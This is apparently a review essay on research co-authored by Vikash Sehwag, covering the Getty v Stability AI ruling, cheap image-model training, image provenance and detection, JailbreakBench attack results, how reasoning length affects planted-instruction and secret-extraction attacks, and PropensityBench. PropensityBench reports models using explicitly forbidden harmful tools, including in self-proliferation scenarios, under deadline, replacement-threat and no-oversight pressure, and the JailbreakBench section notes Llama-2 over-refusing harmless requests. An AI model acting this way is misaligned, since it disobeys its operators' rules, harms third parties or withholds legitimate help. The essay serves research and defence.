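The High Court in London addressed that question on 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case brought by the picture agency against the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because, as Tobitt (2025) reported, it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. According to Adde (2026), the remaining copyright issue was whether importing and distributing the finished model infringed Getty's rights. The judge ruled that it did not, writing that the model "itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in European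 Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

According to the law firm CMS, Getty did win a narrow trade-mark point because early versions of the model had reproduced iStock and Getty Images watermarks. This is consistent with the findings on duplication, since the same watermark appears on a very large number of pictures.

The ruling and the 2023 paper are compatible. The judge was writing about the works in the case, and a model can reproduce a hundred of its training pictures while holding no usable copy of nearly all the others. But her description of the weights as purely the product of learnt patterns leaves open how to describe those hundred. In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal. According to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025), the point for the Court of Appeal is whether a model can be an "infringing copy" under the 1988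 copyright act. Getty argues that it can, even if nobody made an actual copy. If the court agrees, the number of memorised pictures will matter much less, because liability could follow from how the developer made the model.

### Training a generator for $1,890

Carlini and colleagues could run controlled experiments only on small models because they estimated that training one large model would cost millions of dollars. At Sony, Sehwag worked on reducing that cost. In *Stretching Each Dollar*, Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained MicroDiT, a text-to-image model with 1.16 billion weights, for $1,890. Sehwag was the first of the paper's five authors.

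Like Stable Diffusion, MicroDiT works on compressed pictures. A pair of networks called an autoencoder does the compression: the encoder turns a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns the grid back into a picture. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels the grid is 32 by 32, and the model divides it into 256 patches. The cost of training is roughly proportional to

pictures processed × weights × patches per picture

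The team reduced the number of patches but kept the number of weights high so that the model could learn many kinds of object. Other researchers had tried removing a random share of the patches during training. This works badly when the share is large, because most of the picture never reaches the model.

Sehwag and colleagues hid patches later in the process. A small network, the patch-mixer, first processes all 256 patches and blends information between them. The program then discards 75% at random, and the large network trains on the remaining 64, which each carry some information about the rest of the picture. A short final stage of training uses every patch, as does the finished model.

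In small-scale tests this gave an FID of 7.09, compared with 9.38 for a model that achieved the same saving with larger patches. With equal computation, hiding 75% of the patches gave a slightly better FID than training a smaller network (6.96 against 7.09), but hiding 87.5% gave a worse one (8.35 against 7.52).

The full model trained on 37 million pictures, of which 22 million were real and 15 million came from other generators. Training took 2.6 days on a machine with eight H100 chips. The table compares the model with other open models, using the older A100 chip as a common measure. The FID scores are for captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

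| Model | Weights | Days on eight A100s | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroDiT | 1.16 billion | 6.6 | 12.66 |
| PixArt-α | 0.61 billion | 94.1 | 7.32 |
| Würstchen | 0.99 billion | 128.1 | 23.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 billion | 781.2 | 11.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.86 billion | 1,041.6 | 9.12 |

MicroDiT cost about a fourteenth as much to train as PixArt-α and less than a hundredth as much as Stable Diffusion 1.5, but both of those models made better pictures by this measure. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the caption asked for, MicroDiT scored 0.46, compared with 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.50 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 3. MicroDiT was poor at counting and at placing objects, and couldn't spell simple words.

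FID may not measure everything that matters. A version trained only on real pictures had almost the same score, 12.72. But GPT-4o, which the team used as a stand-in for human judges, preferred the version trained on both kinds. On one set of prompts, it chose that version in 63% of comparisons and the real-only version in 21%.

The $1,890 covers the final training run at rented-chip prices, but not the earlier cost of compressing the pictures and processing the captions. MicroDiT also depended on an autoencoder, a text encoder and millions of generated pictures from models that other people had paid to train. A small team can now build a decent generator cheaply only because richer developers have released theirs.

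The paper argues that because larger models keep working better, development concentrates among the companies with the most computing power. Sehwag and colleagues hoped that lower training costs would let more researchers take part. The case for cheap training is stronger for research than for competition, since a model on a par with early Stable Diffusion does not threaten the leading companies commercially. A university could train a hundred models of this size for $189,000, varying the data in each, to run the kind of memorisation experiment that Carlini and colleagues had to confine to CIFAR-10.

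Cheaper training could also help people who want a generator for harmful purposes, which Sehwag and colleagues did not discuss. A developer can filter training data, block prompts and add watermarks, but someone who trains a model alone can skip all three. Another 2024 Sony paper, *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* by Wang, Sehwag and colleagues, lists sexual content, child abuse and plagiarism among the misuses of image generators. The added danger from MicroDiT is probably small, because anyone with harmful aims can already download a better open model and adapt it. The concern would be more serious if the same savings applied to much more capable generators.

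### Tracing a picture to its generator

Developers can add an invisible watermark to each picture their model makes, but this slightly lowers the picture's quality and doesn't help identify pictures made without a watermark. Wang and colleagues, with Sehwag as second of six authors, looked for a trace that is present even without a watermark.

Their method, LatentTracer, uses the decoder from the model's autoencoder. A decoder can't produce every possible picture. If a picture x came from decoder D, some grid a must exist for which D(a) is almost exactly x. For a photograph, or a picture from another decoder, the best available match is usually worse. The program therefore searches for the best grid and checks how much error remains:

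error(x) = min_a L( D(a), x )

L measures the difference between two pictures. If the error is below a threshold, the program attributes x to the model. The team sets the threshold in advance from the errors on 100 pictures that the model is known to have made.

Earlier searches started from a random grid, ran slowly and often got stuck. Wang and colleagues started from the encoder's estimate, which was about a hundred times closer to the right answer. Their search took 20 to 30 seconds per picture, a quarter of the time needed from a random start. In tests with 500 pictures from the model and 500 from elsewhere, LatentTracer averaged 93.4% accuracy when the others came from a different generator and 97.9% when they were real. An older method, RONAN, scored about 50% on the comparison between generators, no better than guessing.

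The method wrongly attributed 85 of 500 pictures from the newer Stable Diffusion XL to Stable Diffusion 1.5. It made far fewer errors on real pictures, attributing 10 of 500 to version 1.4, but even a 2% error rate is a problem when few of the pictures examined come from the model. If only 100 of 10,000 pictures did, the method would find about 97 of them and wrongly flag 198 of the others, so about two out of three flagged pictures would be false alarms.

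LatentTracer also needs full access to the model, which suits a company checking its own generator better than an outside investigator. It identifies a model's decoder, and many models share the same one, so it can't tell Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 1.5. It would probably also confuse MicroDiT with Stable Diffusion XL, because MicroDiT uses Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder.

LatentTracer's accuracy fell gradually as the team edited the pictures, to 89.3% after medium-quality JPEG compression and 79.8% after a strong increase in contrast. They argued that anyone trying to avoid detection would have to damage the picture visibly, but their evidence came from ordinary edits, not from adversarial examples made to fool LatentTracer.

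### Telling generated pictures from real ones

Often people need to know whether a picture is real but have no suspect model to check. *CO-SPY* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for this purpose. Sehwag is listed last of the five authors.

Existing detectors were weak on either compressed images or images from new generators. Some look for faint pixel patterns that generators leave behind. These worked on new generators, averaging 85% accuracy, but their accuracy fell by about 17 points after light JPEG compression, which many websites apply to every upload. Others look at content, such as badly drawn hands. They lost only about 2 points after compression, but did little better than guessing on recent generators.

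Combining the two kinds of evidence directly only averaged their results, so Cheng and colleagues improved each one first. For the pixel patterns, they passed a picture through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and examined the difference between the output and the original, because this difference survives compression better. For content, they used CLIP, a network trained on a vast set of captioned pictures, and left its weights unchanged so that it wouldn't adapt too closely to one generator. A final network sets how much each kind of evidence counts for each picture.

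They trained CO-SPY on pictures from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested it on pictures from 22. With compression applied, its average accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier detector. It scored 86.1% on FLUX.1-dev, one of the newest models in the test, but only 64.9% on one version of the Playground generator. Fusing, an older detector, did better than CO-SPY on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 99.2% against CO-SPY's 92.0%, but scored only 52.9% on FLUX.1-dev.

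CO-SPY was less accurate on pictures collected from the web, averaging 77.4% across five sources and scoring 74.9% on Midjourney v6. The next best detector averaged 62.8%. Half the pictures in each test were real, so guessing would give 50%. An error rate of almost one in four is too high for a website to remove pictures based on CO-SPY alone, and the generators in the test date from 2024 or earlier. Cheng and colleagues also tried blur, noise, resizing and colour changes, and accuracy stayed above 75% even at the strongest settings. But CO-SPY is itself an image classifier, so someone passing off a fake could try to fool it with an adversarial example.

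## Language models: jailbreaks, longer reasoning and harmful choices under pressure

By 2024, researchers studying jailbreaks were counting successes in different ways, and many kept their prompts private, so others couldn't check the results. RobustBench had addressed much the same problem for image classifiers. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) set up a shared test and a public leaderboard built on RobustBench's code.

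### A common test for jailbreaks

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The team wrote 55 of them and took the rest from earlier collections. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. For example, the counterpart to a request for a fake charity's business plan is a request for a description of businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests help identify models and defences that refuse anything on a sensitive subject.

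For each harmful request G, the attacker looks for a prompt P such that

judge( model(P), G ) = true

P can be any text of any length, and the attacker may know the model's weights or see only its replies. The rules bar the attacker from changing the operator's standing instructions, writing the start of the model's reply or using images. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer faces no such limits, so the scores may understate how easily people can misuse those models.

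The scores also depend on the judge, so Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with three human experts. The experts labelled 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority label counted as correct. The team added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
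|---|---|---|---|
| Matching fixed phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

They chose Llama-3-70B as the judge. It did about as well as GPT-4, and its weights are public, so no company can change it between tests. Entrants may not use the judge in their own methods, because they could then tune an attack to its mistakes.

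The first results covered four attacks on four models. The figures are the share of the 100 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama-2 resisted the other attacks almost completely, but the last one succeeded on 90% of requests. As with image classifiers, a model that resists the known attacks may still fail against a better one. Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so its attack success rates of zero partly reflect excessive caution. Small differences in the table mean little, since the sampling error on 100 requests is about three percentage points even at a 90% success rate. Because the models wrote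 only 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply by default, a successful attack shows that a model began to comply, but not that its help would have worked.

The scores probably overstate how well the defences work. Erase-and-Check, the best of the three in the main comparison, cut the strongest attack's success on GPT-4 from 78% to 10%. But the team tested the defences with prompts found on the undefended model, and an attacker who knew about the defence could look for better ones.

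The 2024 percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because all four models are several generations old. A low score for a newer model would be weaker evidence now, since developers may have trained on the published requests and jailbreaks. The comparison of judges is probably more useful today. It shows that the choice of judge alone can greatly change a result, and anyone can test a new judge on the 300 labelled examples.

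### Safety and security

Some critics doubt that jailbreaks matter much, because a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are often naive and impractical. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace this dispute to two different aims. Safety means preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security means protecting the system from people who want to exploit it. A useless bomb recipe is a minor safety problem, but it is still a security failure because an attacker has broken the developer's protections. Studying such failures now could help as models become more capable, which is a good reason to research jailbreaks but not to treat each one as an emergency.

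Safety and security call for different measurements. Safety work often deals with accidents, so it tries to reduce the average loss over the inputs a system is likely to receive. Security work, such as adversarial training, tries to reduce the largest loss an attacker can cause. An attacker who knows how to trigger a fault may cause it every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million uses.

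Improving safety sometimes weakens security, or the reverse. Adversarial training makes a classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, and those extra mistakes can be dangerous too. Qi and colleagues also cite watermarks on AI-generated content, which help honest users even though a determined attacker can remove them. The watermark example reflects different standards more than a conflict, since a weak watermark does no harm unless a law or a website relies on it to stop deliberate deception.

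The paper's main recommendation is that governments and companies name both aims explicitly. Testers should state whether they are looking for accidents or simulating a determined attacker, and should judge a safeguard separately against each. Medical devices offer a precedent. American regulators already had safety rules for them, but in 2014 had to issue separate guidance to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. The wording also matters in diplomacy, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security. A country that signs an agreement on "AI safety" might not expect it to cover attacks.

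Qi and colleagues are more convincing on the need to consider both safety and security than on what to do when the two conflict. They want officials to understand the trade-offs but offer no way to settle them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise calls for a single framework, with monitoring for both accidents and signs of intrusion.

The paper is weak evidence of Sehwag's own opinions, since he was ninth of its 25 authors. His views are generally hard to distinguish from his colleagues' in his publications. As of May 2025, his thesis was the only work dblp listed with him as sole author, and his 2023 award talk was on a technical subject.

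### Does longer reasoning help?

Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a misleading instruction added, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero. For harmful requests, longer reasoning helped against a collection of known jailbreaks, but not against an automated attacker that could keep rephrasing the request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules.

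OpenAI also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The attackers still succeeded at the highest level, but they needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. The three levels in between differed little from one another.

Wu and colleagues, with Sehwag as sixth of seven authors, noticed that this research assumed attackers couldn't see the reasoning. Users of open models and some commercial ones can see it. The team tested 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion weights and varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They stopped a model when it reached the limit and prompted it to continue if it finished early.

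They used three tests. In the first, a document contained a planted instruction, which the model was supposed to ignore. In the second, a user tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions. The third consisted of plain harmful requests. The table gives examples of how the share of attacks resisted changed from the shortest to the longest reasoning.

| Test | Counting only the final answer | Counting only the reasoning |
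|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Extracting a secret | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed at about 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

The gains probably came from the instructions in the prompt. In the tests with planted instructions and secrets, the prompt specified what the model should ignore or protect, and longer reasoning gave the model more chance to apply that rule. The harmful requests came with no such guidance.

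Wu and colleagues explain the losses with a simple bound. Suppose that every token of reasoning has a probability of at least p of being harmful, for instance by giving away a secret. The chance of at least one harmful token among L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, this is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, for 100 tokens. For 16,000 tokens it is about 80%.

Adding text can't remove a secret that the reasoning has already revealed, so the total risk can't fall as the visible text grows. But the climb towards 100% depends on the doubtful assumption that the risk per token never drops below p. Once a model starts refusing, it may produce thousands of tokens explaining why, with almost no chance of revealing anything. If the risk starts at 0.0001 per token but halves every 1,000 tokens, the total risk levels off at about 13%, however long the reasoning gets. The experiments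 are therefore better evidence than the formula, and they do show large losses.

How much those losses matter depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer says. Dangerous instructions in the reasoning can also be useful to someone, even if the model ends by refusing. But a person who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the model's answer or actions, and Wu and colleagues accept that its reasoning is then much less of a concern. The fall from 90% to below 20%, the most striking result in the paper, is therefore probably the least worrying. One planted question in their test was what books are mainly made of. A model could mention "paper" in its reasoning, ignore the question and do its task properly, yet still fail when the team looked only at its reasoning.

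Hiding the reasoning reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Some models can use tools while they reason, so a planted instruction may cause harm before there is any answer to check. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning resisted 100% of attacks when it reasoned for 100 tokens and about 87% when it reasoned for 8,000. Entrants in a public competition also extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The safest course is to keep secrets out of a model's instructions.

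McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) later examined why longer reasoning helps in some cases and not others. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, they proposed the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps more when an attack resembles something in the model's training data. If the hypothesis is right, adversarial training and longer reasoning should work best together.

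McDonald and colleagues tested this on models that answer questions about pictures. They repeated a defensive instruction up to five times and counted the steps an attacker needed to force a wrong answer. For a model without adversarial training, repetition raised the average only from 6.2 steps to 7.4. For the model with the most adversarial training, it rose from 25.4 to 63.2. A test of step-by-step reasoning on 200 attacked pictures gave weaker support. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the first model and 11 points for the second, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

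The RICH predicts when extra computation will improve the answer, while Wu and colleagues mainly warn about what the reasoning reveals before the answer, so the two are compatible. McDonald and colleagues note that a longer prompt avoids the problem because it adds no visible reasoning. That works for their repeated instruction, but not for models that need long reasoning to perform well.

### Harmful choices without an attacker

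PropensityBench tests whether a model will choose a harmful action when it has a job to finish and nobody is trying to trick it, unlike the work described so far, in which someone is trying to make a model fail. The team, led by Udari Madhushani Sehwag, calls the tendency to choose such actions propensity, as distinct from the ability to carry them out. The acknowledgments describe Vikash Sehwag's contribution as advisory.

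The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources without permission. Each scenario gives the model a task and two simulated tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the damage it would do. But the safe tool always returns an error, with a notice that the fault is in the system, not in how the model used the tool.

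The model then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. There are six kinds of pressure:

- a deadline
- financial losses
- a shortage of computing resources
- a threat to replace or restrict the model
- an offer of more power
- a hint that nobody is checking

Running each scenario once with each kind gives 5,874 tasks. A run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or gets through every message without using it. The model can also decline to continue at each stage.

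The propensity score is the percentage of tasks in which the model used the harmful tool, averaged over the four areas. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest scorer, this was

(65.5 + 74.1 + 86.0 + 90.5) / 4 = 79.0%

The table shows seven of the 12 models tested. For the last column, the team gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left their functions and the warnings unchanged.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless names |
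|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When the team asked whether the harmful tools were allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these scores.

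The scores in the table don't isolate the effect of pressure. The no-pressure score covers only the first of 13 stages, while the score under pressure covers all of them, which gives a model many more chances to fail. If a model's chance of failing in a given scenario stayed the same at every stage, a no-pressure score of s could grow to at most 1 − (1 − s)^13. For GPT-4o this limit is 46.5%, almost exactly its actual score, so repetition could explain the whole rise. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the limit is only 39%, half its actual score, so something else must have contributed, either the pressure or the growing number of errors. Replacing the pressure messages with neutral reminders would help separate these effects.

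The result on tool names is more reliable because both versions went through the same stages. In one scenario, a tool name that referred to forcing "privilege escalation" was replaced with one about enabling direct access to logs. Changes of this kind raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the model received the same explicit warning each time. Its caution apparently depended heavily on alarming words. This matters in practice because software developers rarely give dangerous functions names that make the danger clear.

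A more basic objection to PropensityBench is that a model might recognise it as a test, because the tools are simulated and the safe one never works. The model might then behave better than usual, or treat the harmful tool as part of a game. The setup also leaves it no honest way to finish the job. Real systems do break down for long periods, though, and a trustworthy assistant should then stop and report the problem. PropensityBench is a reasonable test of whether a model will do that, but a poor basis for predicting how often one would cause harm in real use, where safe tools usually work and other safeguards may be in place. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that using real tools in a sealed test environment would be more realistic.

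They also conclude that a model's general ability has little to do with its propensity, because the correlation between the two was only about 0.10. With just 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.6, so more capable models could still be considerably safer or considerably less safe. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the test, and their scores could be very different. Even models from the same company can differ widely, with o3 at 10.5% and GPT-4o at 46.1%, so it would be unwise to assume that a successor behaves like the model before it.
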